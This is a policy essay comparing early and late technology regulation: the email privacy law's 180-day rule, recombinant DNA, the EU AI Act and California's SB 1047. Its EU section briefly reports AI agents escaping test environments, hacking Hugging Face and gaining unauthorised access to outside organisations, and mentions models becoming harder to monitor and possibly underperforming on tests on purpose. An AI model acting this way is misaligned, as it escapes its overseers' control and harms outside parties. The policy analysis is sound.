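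The act made protection depend on a message's age. Investigators needed a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, to read an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For an older message, they could use a subpoena, which no judge has to approve in advance, or a court order with a lower standard of proof. If they used either of these, they had to notify the user, but they could often delay the notice.

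This distinction made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive, so users typically dialled in and downloaded their mail, and most providers deleted their own copies within a few months. A House committee reasoned that a message kept for longer resembled an ordinary business record held by someone else. Later commentators usually say, more simply, that Congress assumed people had abandoned their old mail.

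Cheap storage made that assumption false. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a free gigabyte of space, hundreds of times what its main rivals offered, and encouraged users to keep their messages instead of deleting them. Millions of people came to store years of private correspondence with a provider. Under the act, the police could get those old emails without a warrant, though they still needed one to take an old letter from somebody's desk.

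A court dealt with the problem before Congress did. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of the businessman Steven Warshak's emails without a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in email stored with a provider, and that the act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed the government to read such email without a warrant. The court still let prosecutors use Warshak's emails because the investigators had relied on the act in good faith.

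Large email providers then began to demand warrants nationwide. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled basis for treating email differently after 180 days. By then almost nobody defended the distinction in public, but Congress did not repeal it. The House of Representatives passed the Email Privacy Act by 419 votes to 0 in April 2016. In the Senate, the bill's sponsors withdrew it from committee after other senators proposed amendments, including one that would have expanded the FBI's power to collect internet records without a court order. The House passed the bill again in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it.

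Part of the opposition came from civil regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, cannot apply for criminal warrants, and it did not want to lose the option of getting email from providers by subpoena. This is rule lock-in, but only partial, because Congress could still amend the same part of the act and did so in 2001 and 2018 for other purposes. It probably felt little urgency about this clause because *Warshak* and the providers had already removed most of its practical effect.

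The 180-day threshold is still in the federal statute, forty years after Congress set it. Most investigators get a warrant anyway, but outside the four states that *Warshak* covers, this depends largely on government policy, companies' willingness to insist on one, and state laws such as California's. The act was worthwhile overall, since it protected recent email 24 years before the court did. But Congress made a mistake in basing a permanent rule on the price of storage at the time, without setting a date to review it.

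### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often to copy it inside bacteria. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had found a much easier way to splice genes, so many more laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

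In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. They had no evidence that such work had hurt anybody, but researchers appear to have respected the pause.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Besides sealed rooms and protective equipment, they proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines that set four levels of physical containment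 and prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

Scientists then investigated the fears. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. Government researchers also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The mice rarely or never became infected, although the virus itself infected them easily. The NIH loosened its guidelines substantially in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them, and again in 1980. Within a few more years, most experiments required little beyond good laboratory practice.

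#### Why relaxation was easy

Because the guidelines were not a statute, the director of the NIH could change them after public notice and comment, without a vote in Congress. A standing NIH committee on recombinant DNA met regularly and could consider proposed changes as evidence came in. Congress nearly replaced this arrangement with a more rigid one. Its members introduced about a dozen bills on gene splicing in 1977, and if one had passed, legislators might have had to approve each later relaxation of the rules.

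There was also little money at stake. Genentech, the first major company in the field, opened in 1976, and its first drug, human insulin, won US approval only in 1982. Berg wrote in 2008 that agreement had been possible because most of the scientists worked for public institutions and could speak freely. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the danger came from research itself, which governments can control through funding even when they know little about the risk.

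However, every correction relaxed the guidelines. The people they restricted wanted this, and scientists had a strong voice in the decision. The case doesn't show that the NIH would have tightened its rules as readily if the mice had fallen ill, especially once companies outside its control had invested in the technology. A weak AI law would need tightening, which is harder because many of the companies it covers would object. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also leaves open the possibility that experts knew too little to judge the danger and got lucky.

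#### What Asilomar left out

The organisers deliberately limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private by deciding among themselves to impose the pause and then to lift it.

The narrow agenda had an advantage, because the participants probably couldn't have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering in four days. But that doesn't justify leaving other people out of the decision about safety. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, paused the riskier experiments there and appointed a panel of residents to examine them. After months of hearings, the panel let the work proceed with some extra safeguards. Ordinary citizens could evidently reach a workable decision about a technical risk without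 stopping the research for long.

### What separates the cases

Leaded petrol and recombinant DNA are probably the most useful comparison among the three cases, because they suggest that a promise to review a decision achieves little unless somebody has the money and authority to keep it. The initial decisions were too similar to explain the different outcomes. Both Howell's committee in 1926 and the NIH in 1976 allowed most uses of a technology under conditions and called for more study. But the NIH had the money to commission the studies and the authority to act on them, whereas the Surgeon General had to ask Congress for both. Early knowledge does not explain the outcomes either, since experts in 1925 knew more about the dangers of lead than biologists knew in 1974 about the dangers of gene splicing.

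In the email case, the mistake was easy to find, because anyone with a full inbox could see that the 180-day assumption no longer held. But it was hard to correct, because only Congress could change the text, and a bill with almost unanimous support in one chamber could still fail in the other. With leaded petrol, the mistake was harder both to find and to correct. The harm was invisible without careful research, the industry paid for most of the research, and the remedy required changes to refineries and engines as well as to the law.

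These three cases don't show whether governments more often regulate too early or too late. They are well known because they illustrate a point, so they are a poor sample. Needleman and Gee's chapter comes from a collection called *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose editors looked for warnings that people had ignored. A warning that proved false is less likely to get a chapter. Early rules that officials later amended also attract little attention, and if a rule stopped somebody from developing a useful product, there may be no record of the loss.

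A fair estimate would need a different set of cases, such as every technology about which experts raised a serious alarm in a given decade, whatever happened afterwards. Researchers would still have to decide how to classify each case. Leaded petrol usually counts as an example of regulating too late, but officials examined it within three years of its going on sale. One could equally describe the 1926 report as an early, wrong decision that nobody corrected for half a century.

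## The EU AI Act: a law drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, while the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, were still working on the text. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU first amended it in July 2026. Legislators have therefore already had to adapt these early rules twice, before and after they became law.

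### Rules for products and uses

The Commission modelled the bill on EU product-safety law, which covers products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Legislators set general requirements, and standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. A manufacturer that follows the specifications can presume its product complies. The duties apply when somebody places the product on the market or puts it into service.

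The bill sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed a system as "high-risk" if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection, or if it served a listed purpose in one of eight areas, including hiring, education and policing. Makers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Makers of chatbots would have to tell users they were talking to a machine. The bill set no requirements for most other systems.

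This was a reasonable design in 2021, when most commercial AI systems did one job and a regulator could judge most of the risk from that job. But the bill had no category for a single model that could rank job applicants, tutor a child and write malicious code.

### The late addition of model duties

Some governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT came out. The Council's position of December 2022, which officials had largely drafted by then, included a short section on general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk requirements should apply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to fit generative models into the Act.

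Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers. The dispute threatened the whole bill until negotiators settled it in December 2023, after three days of talks.

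Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

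Negotiators left the practical detail to a voluntary code of practice, which outside experts drafted. The Commission published it in July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began. The EU had agreed on duties for AI models about a year after ChatGPT's release, but developers did not have to follow them until 32 months after the release, and the Commission could not enforce them until 44 months after it.

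The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Compliance was patchy when these powers took effect. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reports vague summaries as well as missing ones. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source without stating which version they had used.

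### The digital omnibus

The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the institutions they relied on were not ready. The standards bodies were late with the specifications that companies needed to show compliance. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be, although the deadline was the previous August, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

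In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. Euronews (2025) reported that the delay would affect AI for analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications.

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once the standards were ready, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for but may come before the standards are ready. The two sides had hoped to agree in April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a dispute over the list of regulated products delayed them. Machinery makers had complained that they had to satisfy two overlapping laws, and the final deal moved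 most AI rules for machinery into the machinery regulation.

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The EU had taken eight months to postpone that deadline. Until the last few weeks, a company that sold CV-screening software had to prepare for a deadline that might be postponed, while a competitor that gambled on a delay saved the cost of preparing.

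The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out the revised schedule. By 5 December 2026, everything in this table applied except the two high-risk categories:

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the original eight practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
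| Disclosure and labelling of AI content | August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay will also have effects after 2027. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, a company that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. Sixteen more months of new hiring and credit-scoring systems may therefore qualify for this exemption. However, AI companies often redesign their products, which would limit the exemption's effect.

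The EU also loosened other rules. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component.

But some of the amendments made the law stricter. Parliament and the Council added the two new bans to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations, as "nudification" apps spread. The AI Office also gained authority over many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

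### A gap inherited from product law

Product-safety law can usually wait until a product goes on sale, because a lift that is still in the workshop cannot hurt passengers. But an AI model that can act on the internet during a test can do harm before it is sold. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

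The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

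Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers such incidents. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Read literally, this would exempt an escape during pre-release testing. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may still cover models that are never released to the public.

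One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, offers some support for this. It exempts a model used only for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, agrees that the Act exempts development before any deployment but finds it uncertain whether the Act covers models in internal use. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

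The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents. She may be right, since no court has ruled on the question. But *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies and their lawyers were already asking in April 2025 how the Act applied during development, and the omnibus passed fifteen months later without settling that question.

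### Leicht's moving target

In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht uses the Act's history to argue that nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively. He was writing in July 2025, just after the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. He thought the moratorium was a bad idea, because governments might need to act at short notice, but he also thought its opponents had neglected the question of when it is too early to regulate.

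In his account, EU lawmakers repeatedly wrote rules for the current technical approach, only for developers to change it. They began with rules for individual AI systems just before general-purpose models took over. They then added a compute threshold and duties that applied before release, but developers began releasing models in frequent small updates and relying more on computing power used after training. The code of practice had to address these changes.

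Leicht doubts that legislators could have foreseen these changes. The same chips serve almost any approach to AI, so tracking who buys them reveals little about what comes next. Effects on jobs and economic growth are easier to observe, but a sudden improvement in AI could do serious damage before those effects appear in the statistics.

Leicht considers two ways around the problem. Legislators could write rules that work for any technical approach, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports. He supports these but thinks they are too modest for the problem, and that politicians are reluctant to champion small measures against an enormous danger. Legislators could also pass rules that take effect only when AI reaches some measurable level of capability. He expects this to fail because developers could have a model deliberately score badly on the test, and because voters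 give little credit for a law that is not yet in force.

Leicht is right about what the drafters missed, but much of what they wrote does not depend on the technical approach. The 2021 draft classed using AI to rank job applicants as high-risk, which includes an employer doing so with a chatbot, whichever model it runs on. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks doesn't mention any training method either, though the threshold that triggers it does. The European Commission also holds that the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the definitions are broad enough to make it plausible.

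The main reply to Leicht is that the EU could respond quickly because it was already working on a law. When ChatGPT arrived, the EU had a bill, negotiators who knew the subject and a political commitment to finish, so it could agree on duties for AI models within about a year. Britain had no AI bill to amend. Something similar happened in 2026, when a package meant mostly to relax the Act also included the two new bans.

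Negotiators saved time by attaching the model duties to a framework built for products, which is partly why it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. A bill drafted from scratch in 2023 might have started with training and testing, but it might not have passed, since three of the EU's largest member states resisted binding model duties even when the rest of the law was nearly finished. The EU probably could not have got a better model chapter at the time.

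### Did European rules keep models out?

Critics of early regulation often predict that companies will withhold new technology from places that regulate it first. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard et al., June 2026) is the best available test of this prediction for AI. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Lidiard and colleagues checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

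The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, or about 41 and 26 releases. The study's total of 68 cases therefore appears to count a release twice if it was delayed or withheld in both markets. Lidiard and colleagues tentatively attribute 56 of the 68, or 82%, mainly to regulation. They attribute nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

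A week's delay and a permanent absence count equally in these percentages. The effect was much smaller for the best models. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many tests. The EU waited once, in 2024, when Anthropic took 71 days to offer Claude 3 Opus to Europeans through its web app. Even then, European developers could build on the model from the day it launched in America.

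Most of the regulatory delays came from data protection law, especially uncertainty about training on personal data. The main obstacle was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which was not written with language models in mind. Lidiard and colleagues found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for AI models applied for only the last ten months of the period and could not yet be enforced.

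The UK has broadly similar data protection law but had fewer delays. Lidiard and colleagues think this is probably because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. Delays became less common, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market. Clearer guidance may have helped, but the companies also hired more compliance staff and had more to gain from selling everywhere. By then, US national security policy may have become the bigger barrier, since export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

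The study probably overstates the role of regulation in some cases, because a company whose product is not ready may prefer to blame EU rules. It could also miss some of regulation's effects, because a count of releases by four American companies would not include a European start-up that never launched, or a feature that a developer quietly left out of its European version.

### Which warnings about early rules came true

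The warning that early drafters would aim at the wrong thing was correct. The Commission did not foresee how important general-purpose models would become, although it had expert advice and OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ten months before the proposal. This was an example of the information problem, and another year of consultation would probably not have solved it.

The stronger warning, that the mistakes would then be permanent, has less support. The EU added a chapter, moved deadlines, narrowed a key definition and replaced the draft's list of AI techniques with a broader description of what an AI system does. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning, and gives this as a reason it is less stable. The Act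 is therefore fairly easy to correct, but this leaves companies with more uncertainty.

The Act's basic structure has changed much less. The high-risk uses still fall into eight areas, as they did in 2021. The Commission can add a use within one of them, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation. The central duties still depend on placing a product on the market or putting it into service. This is weaker evidence of rule lock-in than it seems, because nobody with the power to propose a change has yet tried to make one and failed. The Commission maintains that it doesn't need to propose one.

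So far, little evidence supports the prediction that early rules would drive frontier models away, though the real test began only in August 2026, when fines became possible. The EU delayed the high-risk rules because it had set a date for them before it had the standards or national authorities to apply them, not because advances in AI had made them outdated.

The corrections so far have also been fairly easy politically. Industry wanted the later deadlines, and hardly anybody would publicly defend nudification apps. In 2023 the EU imposed duties on model providers that several governments resisted, but the Act was still a bill then. The EU has not yet tightened the model chapter against the wishes of the companies it covers, and it would probably have to do so to make the chapter clearly cover testing before release.

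## SB 1047: California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the argument that it came too early

EU legislators started with products and added duties for AI models late, whereas SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models from the start. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe before they began training. Both houses of the state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Opponents had many objections, including the burden on start-ups and on developers who publish their models' weights. The objection closest to the Collingridge dilemma was that legislators did not yet know enough to write such a law and could safely wait.

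### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

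The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally or recklessly. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

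Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down completely. A complete shutdown meant stopping the training, the model, and every copy or modified version the developer controlled, but not copies that outsiders had downloaded. The developer also had to write and publish a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it, and the developer could redact the published version only for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets.

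Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill would also have barred the developer from going ahead if an "unreasonable risk" remained, which a transparency law does not do.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Even an incident that caused no damage would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for instance because somebody stole the model's weights or because the model did something no user had asked for.

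The bill would have let the Attorney General sue developers for violations, such as failing to take reasonable care, but would not have made them liable for every catastrophe involving their models. A court could consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than its competitors'. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million or $30 million. These penalties are small compared with a harm of $500 million, but the Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

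The bill would have barred employers from punishing employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner. This protection would have extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on AI risks, and to warnings about models too small to be covered by the bill's other rules.

### Amendments and votes

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). A June amendment added the $100 million condition, which reassured start-ups that the law would not cover them. In August legislators dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that they instead gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing state agency.

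The August amendments also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury over false statements to the state, and limited the penalties the Attorney General could seek before harm occurred. Earlier versions had required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but the final bill required "reasonable care", a standard courts already applied in negligence cases.

Anthropic, which had requested several of these changes, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI remained opposed and argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Eight of California's representatives in Congress also intervened against the bill, an unusual step for state legislation. The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August,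 and the Senate approved the final text by 30 to 9 the next day.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act, and he thought a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. But he objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the covered ones, or more so, and the bill might therefore give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and in Newsom's view it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

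TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, because a size threshold can miss a dangerous small model while covering a large one that people mostly use to draft emails. But the bill required developers only to prevent critical harm, so it would not have required separate safeguards for drafting emails. Regulating by use, which Newsom seemed to prefer, had also just proved inadequate for general-purpose models in the EU.

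Newsom wrote that adaptability was critical for such a young technology. He did not mention that the bill would have required a state agency to reset the compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that. He also wanted regulation to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. On the day of the veto, he announced that a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop "workable guardrails".

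Newsom's worry about false security amounts to a fear that the bill would become the upper limit on regulation. This is a good reason to veto a flawed bill only if a better one is likely to follow, and the law he signed a year later was narrower. SB 1047 may still have helped its supporters' cause, since Newsom acknowledged that it had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. The bill's backers took a similar view in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other groups.

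### Ball's case for waiting

The policy writer Dean Ball made the argument about timing in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), an essay published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional while the bill was still before the legislature. Ball later advised the White House on AI and then took a job at OpenAI.

Ball wanted legislators to wait until somebody had demonstrated the potential for catastrophe more clearly, and he accepted that this might happen soon. They could then write a law based on evidence and aimed at the most likely dangers. The evidence would probably also prompt the federal government to act, and he thought it better suited to the job than California. AI research had previously stalled after promising breakthroughs and might stall again. He also feared the precedent, because he expected many other promising technologies in the next decade and did not want governments to regulate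 them based on speculation.

Supporters of the bill replied that by the time the evidence arrived, events would be out of control. Ball answered that this follows only for somebody who believes all of the following:

1. AI models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled.
3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

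He found the leap the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the size and value of the target rather than the attacker's skill, so a model that became just good enough to help might enable a very damaging attack. He also thought a model could give real help to a group making a biological weapon, although the group would still need equipment and laboratory work.

Ball listed four ways in which a dangerous model might be uncontrolled, any one of which would be enough:

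- **A developer publishes the weights of a frontier model from the start.** Training one would cost billions of dollars, and Ball thought it highly unlikely that anyone with that much money would be so reckless.
- **A developer that keeps its weights private controls the model badly.** Such companies can monitor their users and cut them off, and OpenAI had already announced that it had found Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors misusing its models.
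- **Companies such as Meta and Mistral publish an equivalent model soon afterwards.** Ball expected their investors, their employees and public scrutiny to hold them back once a competitor's model had shown the danger.
- **A malicious group or government builds its own.** Few groups could afford to, and a hostile government would hardly care about a lawsuit from California's Attorney General.

He most firmly rejected the idea that governments would be indifferent. He noted that the federal government had taken sweeping control of daily life within weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic, and wrote that under the Defense Production Act it could seize the computers and intellectual property of every leading AI company. He also argued that if California's legislature had come this far with SB 1047 without clear evidence, it would surely act once it had some.

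### Does the argument require all three beliefs?

Ball is right that waiting goes wrong in the way he describes only if his three conditions occur together. But a supporter of the bill need not believe that they will, only that the chance is large enough given how much harm would follow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leap has a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that each of Ball's four routes to an uncontrolled model is unlikely, with a probability of only 0.1, and that they are independent. The chance that at least one occurs is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If governments have a 0.4 chance of failing to act in time, the chance of all three conditions is:

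0.5 × 0.34 × 0.4 ≈ 0.07

Someone could therefore agree with Ball that each route is improbable and that governments would probably respond in time, and still estimate a 7% chance of disaster. If the bill would halve the damage, its expected benefit is about 3.4% of the harm. For a harm of $500 million, the bill's minimum for a cyberattack, that is $17 million, which may not justify several years of compliance costs. For a harm of $100 billion, it is $3.4 billion, which probably would. A moderate chance of each condition is therefore enough to justify the bill only when the potential harm is far above the bill's minimum.

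The conditions also affect one another. A sudden leap, for example, would leave governments less time to respond. If that raised their chance of failure from 40% to 70%, the overall probability would rise from about 7% to 12%.

"Indifferent" is also too demanding a condition, since legislators can care about a problem and still fail to pass a law, as Congress did with the 180-day email rule. SB 1047's timetable was slow compared with Ball's window of 6 to 18 months. Even without a veto, the bill would have taken effect nearly 11 months after its introduction, and the first audits would have come after almost 23.

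Emergency powers are much faster, which is Ball's best reply, but relying on them undercuts another part of his case. He wrote that when the federal government feels threatened, "it tends to lash out aggressively". If so, waiting until it feels threatened is a poor way to get a carefully tailored law.

Ball's list also leaves out a model that acts against its developer's wishes. His confidence in companies that keep their weights private rests mostly on their ability to monitor customers. That does not help much if the model itself is the problem, as when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment in 2026. The bill's definition of critical harm did include harm caused by a model acting with little supervision.

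On the other hand, SB 1047 would not necessarily have made every disaster in that 7% less harmful. Ball points out that the bill could have done little about a hostile state's own model. He also observes that it would not have applied to any model available to the public at the time, so waiting seemed to do no harm for the moment.

But a law that covers no models also costs companies little. In the two-period example, the early rule cost 1 in the first period, and waiting risked a loss of 2. If the law covers no models in the first period and no model is dangerous yet, both fall to zero. The expected cost of the early rule drops from 2.8 to 1.6, and the cost of waiting becomes 4 − 3.8q, where q is the chance of passing an effective law later. Waiting is then better only if q exceeds about 0.63, compared with 0.42 before. With those numbers, Ball's observation supports passing the law early.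 In practice the advantage would be smaller, because companies would spend money preparing, and legislators would learn little about the law's mistakes while it applied to nobody.

### The supporters' case

"We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," Wiener told TechCrunch, in remarks that Engadget quotes, "and then wringing our hands." This time he wanted to "get out ahead of it." The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible, supported the bill.

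Supporters also argued that some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them. Regulators could make flying safer by learning from each crash, but an engineered virus could kill millions before anyone revised a safety standard. This is a strong reason to act before there is proof, but it applies to only some of the harms the bill covered. California could recover from a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage, for example, and learn a good deal from it.

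Wiener also argued that the bill was modest. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he called it a "commonsense measure" that put into law what large AI companies had already promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

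If companies knew enough in 2024 to promise these precautions, legislators arguably knew enough to require them, which answers part of the objection that the bill came too early. But the bill went further than the promises by adding outside audits and a right for the state to sue, and by having courts judge whether a risk was unreasonable. These additions gave the bill most of its force, since a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead. A badly chosen standard would also have been hardest for companies to work around in these provisions.

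### How much evidence a law needs

Newsom insisted that regulation be "based on empirical evidence and science". *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a later article in *Science*, developed this idea more carefully. The three leaders of Newsom's expert group, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped write it. The article argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence. When experts disagree about a type of risk, policymakers can treat the disagreement as a reason to speed up the research.

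In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, had already criticised similar calls for evidence, warning that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. It added that calls for evidence can be a delaying tactic, citing the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. Robert Kehoe's defence of leaded petrol is an even earlier example of this tactic.

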